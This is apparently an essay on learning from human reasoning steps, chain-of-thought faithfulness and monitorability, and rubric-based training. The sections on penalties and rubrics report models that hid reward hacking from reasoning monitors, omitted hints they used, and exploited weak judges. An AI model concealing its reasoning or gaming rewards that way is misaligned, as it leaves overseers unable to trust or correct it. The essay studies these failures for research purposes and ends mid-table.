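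They trained two Llama models and two Qwen models on four kinds of reasoning trace. One kind came straight from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini produced two more, one by summarising R1's traces in under 100 words and the other by writing explanations of them. A program produced the fourth by picking out the relevant facts, which guaranteed that the reasoning was correct. The training set had 3,798 questions and the test set had 950.

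R1's original traces gave the best accuracy for three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces were among the worst to train on. When 100 people rated the traces, 25 for each kind, the order was almost reversed. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, people gave R1's traces 3.46 out of 5 and the program's traces 4.84. They also found R1's traces much more mentally demanding.

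This does not show that being hard to read makes a trace useful. R1's traces are long and wordy, and the short versions may have removed information the models could learn from. People also had to read the long traces in full, which is tiring even if every sentence is clear. None of the four kinds of trace was written by a person, so the study does not show where human reasoning would have ranked.

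Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and produce separate explanations for users. That may be sensible for a product, but it would defeat the purpose of the 2018 proposal, because an explanation written afterwards is not one of the steps that led to the answer.

### What this means for learning from people

If human reasoning is worse than what models find by themselves, developers who insisted on human steps would fall behind those who did not, which is a serious problem for step imitation. The 2018 proposal partly addresses this, since a model could chain together more steps than any one person has time for. The final answer could then be better than one person could produce, but each step would still be limited to human quality, and the method helps only with questions that people can divide up.

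If the main problem is unfamiliar wording, developers could easily fix it by having the model restate each recorded step in its own words and then training it on the restatements. Somebody would have to check that the meaning had survived, but this is easier for one short step than for a page of reasoning. Unfamiliar wording may also matter less in Ought's workspaces, where many steps are brief actions, such as asking for the population of Denmark, that leave little room for differences in style.

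The method in *Weasel* (2026) shows how such a fix could go wrong. The paper reports that training a reasoning model to use websites from expert traces, written by another model or by annotators, could leave it worse than before because the traces didn't match its style. The remedy was to keep the expert's actions and have the model write its own reasons for them. But the model sees the expert's action first and then writes a plausible reason that fits it, much as the shoppers in the stockings study explained their choices. The model may therefore learn to act like the expert but give reasons that differ from the expert's.

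Step approval avoids the mismatch because the model writes its own steps and people only judge them. The poor results from copying human solutions therefore count against step imitation but not step approval. However, Byrnes's reason for optimism, that a model trained mostly to imitate people would mostly behave like them, no longer applies under step approval.

If the problem is that written solutions leave out the reasoning behind them, the remedy is better records of people thinking. Developers are unlikely to pay for those records unless they want the safety benefits.

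All the accuracy scores in these comparisons come from tasks with known answers, where trial and error has its greatest advantage.

DeepSeek's results suggest that skill gained on checkable problems only partly carries over to other tasks. Between Dev1 and Dev2, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the AIME score by 15 points, but AlpacaEval by less than six and IF-Eval by 0.3. In OpenAI's own tests, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for math, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks involving ordinary language. Neither comparison measures how well the models reason about open-ended questions, since people can prefer an answer for its style. DeepSeek says that extending pure reinforcement learning to tasks without a reliable reward is an open challenge.

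## Do written reasoning steps show how the model reached its answer?

A model's written steps are a reason to trust it only if they led to its answer, whether it learned to reason from people or by trial and error. Suppose a woman asks whether to take iron, and the model says yes because her question sounded hopeful, then writes a careful review of the trials to support the advice. A reader could check every step and correct a misquoted study, but the model would still recommend iron. Training it on better steps would improve the review without changing how it reaches its advice.

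Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is whether someone who reads the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Incomplete reasoning can still be monitorable if it mentions what the reader needs to know. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning may leave out the relevant information, it may include the information in a form that is hard to understand, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. Omissions are especially serious because a better reader can't make up for them.

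### Changing the reasoning to see what happens

Researchers often measure faithfulness by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. For example, a model might make the earlier estimate of the number of pineapples in Denmark, assuming one pineapple per person per year, and answer "about 230,000". A researcher can change "one pineapple" to "three" and let the model continue. If the answer triples to about 690,000, the model used the number in the text. If the answer stays at 230,000, it probably came from somewhere else. The researcher can also cut the reasoning off after the population figure, or remove it entirely, and make the model answer at once. If the model still answers 230,000, it didn't need the removed text to reach that answer.

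Another test adds a remark to the question, such as "I heard it was about a million". If the estimate moves towards a million but the reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning has left out part of what produced the answer. Such omissions are common. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models that used a hint disclosed it in well under 20% of cases. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that reasoning models mention hints somewhat more often in their working than in their final answers.

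These tests can mislead. If a researcher changes Denmark's population to 60 million in the written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have read the number and detected the error. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test that leaves the text unedited. Researchers train the model to forget the information in one of its steps, then check whether its answer changes.

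The tests also need a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a number but not for a page of advice. For some structured problems, developers can avoid the question of faithfulness by translating the reasoning into formal symbols, but *Lie to Me* notes that this isn't feasible for open-ended reasoning.

### How early the answer settles

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off a model's reasoning after every sentence and made it answer immediately, to track how its answer changed. Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, changed its answer on only 32% of questions, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

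The average combines tasks with very different results. For each task, the table shows how often the answer stayed the same from start to finish, ignoring changes that quickly reversed, and how much accuracy the model lost when it answered without reasoning.

| Task | Answer never changed | Accuracy lost without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems with numeric answers | 23.5% | 60 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 15 points |
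| Writing a search query | 63.0% | – |
| Choosing one tool from a list | 98.8% | Almost none |

The model tended to choose tools early and explain the choice later. On math problems, however, its reasoning usually changed the answer and accounted for most of its accuracy.

The search queries matter more for the 2018 proposal, because asking for information is the kind of step that people would record in a workspace. On most questions, the query hardly changed after the model had reasoned about it. A reader may therefore learn little from the model's stated reason about why it chose that query, but can still judge the query itself and whether the results answer the question.

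Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the answer never changed on 49% of questions. But the model got only 5% of all questions right, so on most of that 49% it kept a wrong answer throughout. On the 2026 AIME, the answer never changed on 27% of problems, and about a third of the reasoning came after the last change.

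Text written after the answer last changes may still be useful. A reviewer who rereads her notes and finds no mistakes keeps the same conclusion, but rereading would have mattered if she had made a mistake. Still, Datta and colleagues show that much of this text is dispensable on average. They trained a simple detector to predict from the model's internal state when the answer had settled. Stopping there cut about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They did not study much larger models or much longer reasoning, where answers may settle differently.

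*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, offers an explanation for the difference between tasks. The usual kind of language model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it writes the next token. To do more, it has to use its own text as working memory. On hard enough problems, some of the reasoning therefore has to appear in the text, and people can usually understand it because the model learned from human writing. On easier problems, a model may still tend to write down its reasoning, but it doesn't need to.

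Korbak and colleagues do not conclude that the text contains all the important reasoning, even on hard problems. Their argument may also give little reassurance about open-ended questions. A long calculation requires many steps in sequence, but a model can produce a plausible verdict on a research idea at once, and it is hard to show that more thought would have improved it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also warns that recent models can do more without writing anything down, which casts doubt on how long people can rely on reading their reasoning.

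### Answering sub-questions separately

Stuhlmüller expected isolated steps to make written reasoning more faithful, because whoever takes the next step has nothing else to work from.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this idea on an early Claude model. One test question was whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned about the whole question at once. With decomposition, it generated separate questions about what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a kangaroo's pouch is, then used the answers to choose yes or no.

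The researchers compared two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model asked and answered all the sub-questions in a single text. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question. When the model sees only the question about pouches, it has no reason to understate the pouch's size to suit an answer about Scooby-Doo.

The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests. To measure faithfulness, they planted mistakes in the reasoning and, separately, had the user suggest a wrong answer.

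| Method | Right answers | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples but no reasoning | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning on both measures but lowered accuracy by about four points. The improvements on the two measures seem to have different causes. Writing sub-questions accounted for most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes, whether or not the model answered them separately. But sub-questions in one context made the model more vulnerable to a wrong suggestion than an ordinary chain of thought did, and only separating the contexts reduced this vulnerability. This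 supports Stuhlmüller's argument, since separation keeps the suggestion out of the contexts where the model answers the sub-questions.

The suggestion could still influence the final choice, because the model saw the original question again when it combined the answers. Separation also led the model to sometimes write sub-questions that made no sense without their context, then ask them again when it got no useful answer. In another test of bias, where the correct answer to every example was "A", the three methods with reasoning did about equally well.

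Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model from 2023 on short questions with known answers. They gave it instructions and examples but did not train it further, though they thought training might reduce the loss of accuracy.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) try to get a similar benefit within a single model. They describe how information from the question can reach the answer either through the written reasoning or by bypassing it. They trained models to rely more on the route through the reasoning. This made shortcuts and reward hacking easier to see in the reasoning and, in some settings, made the models less likely to follow wrong hints.

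Neither method shows what happens inside a single step. If a model answers a sub-question from a prejudice it learned in training, isolation ensures that it writes down the answer, but not that it writes down the prejudice. Smaller steps leave less room for such unwritten influences, if the question can be divided that far.

### When penalties hide the fault

Process supervision can remove signs of bad reasoning without correcting it. If developers penalise a reasoning step in which a model writes that it will cheat on a test, the model can learn to stop writing about cheating but continue to cheat.

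Suppose a model earns one point for passing a programming test. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The developers subtract two points if the model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 points on average, a shortcut that the model mentions earns −1, and a shortcut that it doesn't mention earns 1. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it would never apply to unmentioned shortcuts.

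In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's chain of thought and look for signs of reward hacking. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) summarises their finding that when training directly penalised those signs, models hid their intent and continued to hack. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* adds that this happened when the training pressure was too strong.

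Google later saw a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The paper gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

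The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

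These figures come from different measures and can't be combined into a single count. If the number of hacks had risen by 26% and 36.4% of them had gone unmentioned, the number mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%. The 61% measures how often hacking-related words appeared, so the model may still have mentioned many of its hacks in fewer or milder words. Still, counting only those words would have suggested that the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing.

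Exposing reasoning to a grader doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI found that grader models had access to the reasoning during part of the training of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear effect on the grades, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely. It also noted that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

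The reviewer explains how an important effect could have gone unnoticed. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, a model's reasoning mentioned a desire for power, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases. The model could learn to stop making such remarks while the overall measure of monitorability hardly changed. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%.

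### The conflict with process supervision

These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safer by supervising its reasoning, because developers may learn less from reading the text as they correct it more. Training only on outcomes puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. Chen and colleagues found that such training made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon stopped. It also doesn't specifically reward readable reasoning, and R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese.

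Korbak and colleagues don't think developers should always avoid supervising the reasoning directly. They say process supervision might help models reason more safely and let people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. If it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the reasoning only slightly less monitorable, developers might reasonably accept that loss. They consider such a benefit "plausible, though far from clear".

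Different kinds of training pressure affect the reasoning differently. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* compared three ways of training models to reason more briefly and found that they made oversight harder in some settings but not in others. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models to write informative reasoning made them easier to monitor and their reasoning more faithful. This is encouraging because the training rewards a model for revealing what it does instead of penalising such disclosures. But it isn't yet clear whether the gains would last through further training.

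### Is imitation safer than punishment?

Step imitation avoids the specific incentive in the programming example because it doesn't reward the model for passing the test. The model therefore gains nothing by taking a shortcut and leaving it out of its written reasoning.

However, imitation also affects what a model leaves out. Training that makes the recorded step more likely makes the alternatives less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1. People rarely write "I can't work this out, so I'll make the numbers fit", so a model trained on their steps will seldom write it either, even when that is what it is doing. If developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's results, it may learn to take shortcuts while still writing like a careful person.

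A reader of Redwood Research's review similarly worried that training on example traces might teach a model that its reasoning should "look nice". The reader was unsure how much this mattered, and guessed that it would make little difference if training on the traces came before reinforcement learning. The review itself warns of another risk, that a model that has learned to leave things out may teach newer models to do the same, because developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones.

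Experiments offer only indirect evidence. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) followed models as they learned from reasoning traces. For part of the training, they often gave the right answer after a wrong or contradictory trace. This mismatch disappeared late in training, but it could persist if training stopped too early. This suggests that models imitating reasoning need enough training before their steps and answers agree. Even then, agreement does not show that a model used the steps to reach its answer, because it could learn to produce a correct trace and a correct answer separately.

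Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-related behaviour its researchers examined in Gemini came from the initial training on text combined with training on examples, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other models. The result suggests that imitation can strongly influence how a model behaves, but it doesn't establish whether good examples make the reasoning more honest or just tidier. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether process supervision, reinforcement learning and distillation make reasoning more faithful or only more useful.

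Researchers could compare the two methods directly by training one copy of a model to imitate good steps and penalising another for bad ones. They would then train both on tasks that reward shortcuts and measure how often each took a shortcut without mentioning it. There is already good evidence that penalties can hide faults, but until someone runs this test, there is only a plausible argument that imitation is less likely to hide them.

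Developers might reduce the conflict by supervising only what a step passes on, such as a search query or the answer to a sub-question, and not the working the model writes to produce it. People could then correct the steps and still read the ungraded working for warning signs. This suits isolated workspaces, where the software already separates a person's notes from her reply. The separation is imperfect for a language model because the same network writes both. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model's outputs to look good can also change its reasoning, and Redwood Research's review says researchers have already observed this.

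## What works when no answer can be checked?

Developers training models on math problems can check whether better-looking reasoning leads to more right answers. For open-ended questions, they must choose something else to treat as evidence of good reasoning, and that choice determines what the model learns. The table compares the main approaches from 2025 and 2026.

| Approach | What counts as evidence of good reasoning | Who or what wrote the reasoning |
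|---|---|---|
| Grading against a rubric | The answer meets a list of criteria | The model in training |
| Working backwards from a good text | The reasoning makes the text easier to predict | A language model that had read the text |
| Learning from expert answers | A critic can't tell the answer from an expert's | The model in training |
| Structured social reasoning | A judge prefers the response | DeepSeek-R1, then the model in training |
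| Traces for conflicting sources | The trace matches labels for each document | Several language models |
| Records of research projects | Researchers say this is why they changed an idea | Researchers |

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. For a question about iron supplements, the criteria might include warning people with haemochromatosis and explaining how the supplements affect anaemia. Each criterion is easier to judge than the whole answer.

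*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such lists into a training signal. A strong language model reads a reference answer to each question and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the question, and GPT-4o-mini judges them against these criteria. Training then makes the better answers more likely, by the same method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

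In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose the iron rubric has an essential criterion (the warning about haemochromatosis), two important ones (anaemia and side effects) and an optional one (when to take the tablets). An answer that omits the warning but meets the rest scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. An answer that gives only the warning scores 0.37.

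In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a test made of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, this improved scores by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's score without a rubric. A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared sources of supervision:

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
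| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

When a model was shown a good answer, it wrote criteria about as useful as those written by people. When it wasn't, its criteria were barely better than a direct comparison with the reference. Imitating expert answers did worst, but those answers did not show how the experts had reached them.

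Rubrics are mostly a more detailed form of outcome supervision. A criterion can require a particular argument, but meeting it does not show that the model used that argument to reach its conclusion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in math, which a reward for right answers would miss.

### Higher scores and worse answers

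GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in *Rubrics as Rewards* during both training and testing, so a model that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could also have done well on the test. To investigate this, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with the same judge and had three stronger models check its decisions. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the judge had just started giving credit for. On medical questions, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or implied a claim without stating it.

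With a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weaker judge did improve on HealthBench for the first 200 steps, but by step 450 it had lost a quarter of that gain, while the judge's scores kept rising.

A stronger judge did not make up for a poor rubric. The panel compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

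Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list all the ways an answer could mislead. They found a correlation, which doesn't prove the cause, and the panel may share some of the judge's faults.

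*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Rubric training raised a small Qwen model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' separate criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

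The researchers blame the problem on adding up points. Before training, they edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore increase its reward more by adding easy details than by getting the main decision right, as in the iron example.

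Their remedy is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

R = Σₖ Wₖ ∏ᵢ qᵢ / Σₖ Wₖ

Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and the product ∏ᵢ qᵢ is 1 only if the answer satisfies all the criteria in that group. If haemochromatosis and side effects form a safety group, the iron answer without the warning loses 1.7 points instead of 1, and its score falls from 0.63 to 0.37. The full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer fails in a specified way, such as by delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the other score, but this was far below the untrained model's 54.1.

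Training the same model to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning, left its score above 54.1. This suggests that rubric training caused the harm, rather than the subject or the questions. By contrast, imitation did poorly in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used different example answers.

Researchers have found other ways that models can exploit rubrics. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, report that some aspects of quality fall systematically as the total score rises. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that gained credit by asserting that they were correct or met the criteria. Scores fell when the judge was told not to reward such claims alone. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method meant to repair faulty rubrics before training starts, and another that hides a random selection of criteria at each training step.

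### Working backwards from a good text

Reasoning before writing helps less with stories and essays than with math, according to *R2-Write* (2026). This may be because models have learned to reason mainly on problems whose answers can be checked. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning better suited to writing by starting with finished texts and searching for thoughts that could have led to them.

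Their method, REER, measures how well a trace explains a text by how predictable it makes the text:

z* = the trace z that minimises PPL(y | x, z)

Here x is the request, y is the finished text, and PPL is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the text well. If the model gives each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A good outline of a story should lower the perplexity.

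A language model first writes a rough plan. Then, while it can see the finished text, it proposes new versions of one part of the plan at a time, and the search keeps the version that lowers the perplexity most. The model is told to avoid copying from the text and to use phrases such as "Hmm... maybe". Wang and colleagues made 20,000 traces this way. The texts came from Reddit stories, old books and existing training sets, and not all of them were written by people.

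They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on the traces and texts, mixed with reasoning about math, code and science. Language models graded the results:

| Model | Long texts | Continuing a text | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 91.3 | 87.5 | 70.6 |
| Rough plans, no search | 83.2 | 84.5 | 65.7 |
| No "Hmm" phrases | 87.0 | 82.8 | 62.0 |
| No REER traces or texts | 82.9 | 73.7 | 57.7 |
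| GPT-4o, for comparison | 83.1 | 87.6 | 77.9 |

The search clearly helped, since traces chosen for predictability worked better than the rough plans. The traces' overall contribution is less certain, because removing them also removed the stories and essays. Training on the texts alone would have separated the two effects, but Wang and colleagues did not report that test.

A trace can predict a text well without resembling the author's thinking. If the plan for a detective story names the murderer on its first line, the ending is easy to predict, even if the author chose the murderer last. People can also misdescribe their own thinking when they explain their choices afterwards. The difference matters little if the aim is better stories, but more for the 2018 proposal, where people were supposed to have taken or endorsed the steps.

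### Learning from expert answers

Finished answers are much more common than records of thinking, so a method that needs only answers would have plenty of material. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) sets up learning from expert answers as a game. A model reasons about a question and writes an answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then sees this answer next to an expert's and either tries to identify the expert's or declares a tie.

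- The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, a smaller amount for a tie, and 0 for a mistake.
- The answering model earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, a smaller amount for a tie, and 0 if the critic picks correctly.

Suppose a tie earns the critic 0.55, one of the values Cai and colleagues tried. A critic with an 80% chance of choosing correctly should choose, because it will earn 0.8 on average. A critic that cannot tell the answers apart should declare a tie, because guessing would earn only 0.5 on average. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess when the answering model succeeded, and the random rewards would make training unstable.

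Cai and colleagues tested the method, called RARO, on the number puzzle Countdown, on math problems and on poetry. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the math and poetry models had seven billion. GPT-5 compared the poetry model's poems with an expert's.

| Training method | Countdown | Math | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
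| Imitating expert answers with added reasons | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward for verified answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, RARO performed almost as well as training with verified answers, but it fell well short on harder math. Its poems won much more often than those of the other methods, though they won only a quarter of the comparisons.

In the second row, a model wrote reasons for the expert answers after seeing them. These reasons improved results on math but badly hurt results on Countdown, perhaps because the small model wrote poor ones. Reasoning written backward from an answer may therefore need a stronger model or a search like REER's to be worth learning from.

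With RARO, the Countdown model learned to try combinations and backtrack when a result was too high, without being shown examples of those steps. This weakens the case for collecting human reasoning steps if the only aim is to make models more capable. RARO does not help with safety in the way the 2018 proposal intended, because the critic never sees the reasoning, so the model can use any reasoning that produces an expert-looking answer.

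### Structured social reasoning

Even experts would not agree on the answers to some questions, such as why a colleague went quiet in a meeting. *Think Socially via Cognitive Reasoning* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from psychology to define six kinds of step for these situations: observation, attribution, motivation, regulation, efficacy and behaviour. In one example, a model predicts how a student, Carlos, will react while a coach chooses the last member of a robotics team. It observes the coach smiling at another student, attributes the smile to deference, considers Carlos's easygoing personality and predicts a friendly nod.

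A language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning steps, using types of step drawn from theories about people. It turned Reddit posts into short situations and built a branching tree of steps for each one. It then ranked the resulting responses and discarded reasoning that was incoherent or explained little. Six people with relevant expertise checked 500 examples and accepted 96.8%.

The training framework, CogFlow, first has a model imitate 3,661 of these traces. It then uses reinforcement learning with the reward

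R = F × (ω₁P + ω₂D + ω₃L)

F is 1 if the steps have the right format and 0 otherwise. P is another model's estimate of the chance that the response beats three reference responses, L favours a moderate length, and D favours kinds of step that are rare among the model's attempts. The three ω values are weights. A kind of step with a frequency of 0.5 contributes 0.7 to the average that makes up D, while one with a frequency of 0.1 contributes 2.3. D discourages repetitive thinking, but it rewards an unusual step whether or not the step suits the situation.

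Zhou and colleagues report that CogFlow improved the social reasoning of language models and helped people make better decisions. The judge is the weak point. The model that supplied P scored 0.59 for consistency with human judgements, and the best ranking method scored 0.64. The people agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. A model trained on such a signal may learn the judge's preferences along with better social reasoning.

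### Traces compared with answers alone

None of these experiments isolates what a reasoning trace adds to an answer. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It uses questions for which a search has returned documents that disagree, are out of date or don't settle the question. Reviewing the evidence on iron supplements is a similar task.

Their models learn to write a trace in a fixed order. They first decide whether each document supports an answer, partly supports it or is irrelevant, and note its key fact. They then classify how the documents disagree, for example as a difference of opinion or as outdated information. Finally, they answer with citations or refuse if the evidence is insufficient.

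Mishra and colleagues trained two models on these traces and copies of the same models on the final answers alone. The table shows how the models did on 736 new questions when given only brief instructions.

| Measure | Llama, answers only | Llama, traces | Qwen, answers only | Qwen, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 57.8 | 69.4 | 51.2 | 68.0 |
| Claims with support and a citation | 71.8 | 85.7 | 68.3 | 83.8 |
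| Conclusion matches the known answer | 69.6 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 68.6 |
| Refusals that were justified | 69.6 | 88.2 | 66.9 | 86.5 |

Traces raised answer quality by 11.6 points for Llama and 16.8 for Qwen. Answer quality combines the two measures below it in the table, and most of the gain came from better support and citations. Llama's score for reaching the known answer rose by only 1.7 points, which is within the study's 3.4-point margin of error. The models mainly learned from the traces to stay close to the evidence and to recognise when it was too weak.

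People did not write these traces either. A committee of language models chose each label by weighted vote, and the highest-weighted model on the winning side supplied the explanation. The committee's verdict matched the majority verdict of human reviewers on 92 of 100 sampled documents, but the reviewers had seen the committee's verdict first. When people reviewed the training set, at least one of the two reviewers changed the label for the type of disagreement in 171 of 943 examples, but the researchers kept the committee's original labels.

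The comparison is imperfect because the models trained on traces also practised the separate parts of the task and saw 3% to 6% more source examples. Mishra and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on the same labels without a connected trace would work as well. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that imitating intermediate judgements can help where the right response is sometimes to refuse.

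### Learning reasons for good behaviour

Similarly, developers can train a model's values by showing it how to behave in particular cases or by teaching it why some behaviour is better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models from Anthropic.

Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

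The advice is the most interesting case because the dilemma was the user's, and the model had to apply what it had learned to its own conduct. This result supports the idea that explanations carry over to new situations better than a list of correct responses does. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the stories also helped, and both kinds of material differed from the test in more ways than in giving reasons. The test also concerned behaviour that its designers were confident was wrong, whereas a model asked whether a research idea is good needs reasons that experts may disagree on.

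### Recording why researchers changed their minds

Records of real research, including the failed attempts that papers leave out, would be closer to what Ought wanted. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) proposes the Research Progress Graph, a way to record the whole research path.

The graph has eight kinds of entry: research questions, new versions of the idea, insights, challenges, literature searches, the literature found, plans for code and experiments, and experimental results. Arrows connect each entry to the ones that led to it. Every arrow has a number showing when the step happened and a note explaining the researcher's reasoning.

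In one project, researchers wanted a program to describe tables in words after seeing only a few hundred examples. Their first program had two parts, one that copied values from the table and one that wrote the words around them. It copied well but wrote ungrammatical sentences. They concluded that a program can easily learn to copy from a few examples but not to write, so they searched for work on language models. While rereading an earlier paper, they realized they could replace the writing part with GPT-2 and keep the copying part. A record of only the first and last ideas would suggest that they had simply added GPT-2.

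These entries resemble the steps in Ought's workspaces. Li and Chen suggest training a model to predict the next entry from the graph so far, which would be step imitation with larger steps, but they have not trained one. They drew graphs for eight projects. The researchers involved had annotated or confirmed four of these, and the other four rely on what the researchers published. Dates and experiment logs can confirm the order of events, but not whether the stated reasons were the real ones, so Li and Chen recommend recording reasons while the work is under way.

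The method did poorly in a small pilot. Starting from three early research ideas, an AI system that followed the graph lost all three comparisons with a system that revised its ideas after reviews, and all three with one that searched the literature. It generated only about 5,000 tokens, while the others generated 13,000 or more. The judge also treated its citations of earlier work as a sign that its ideas were unoriginal, while a competing system's bolder, unchecked claims seemed more novel.

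Li and Chen then tested the judge. For each of 26 early research ideas, they had it compare the version the researchers went on to develop with a language model's quick, untested rewrite. The judge saw only the two texts and compared them in both orders. A preference counted only if it was the same both times.

| Question | Researchers' version | Untested rewrite | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
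| Which is more novel? | 19 | 3 | 4 |
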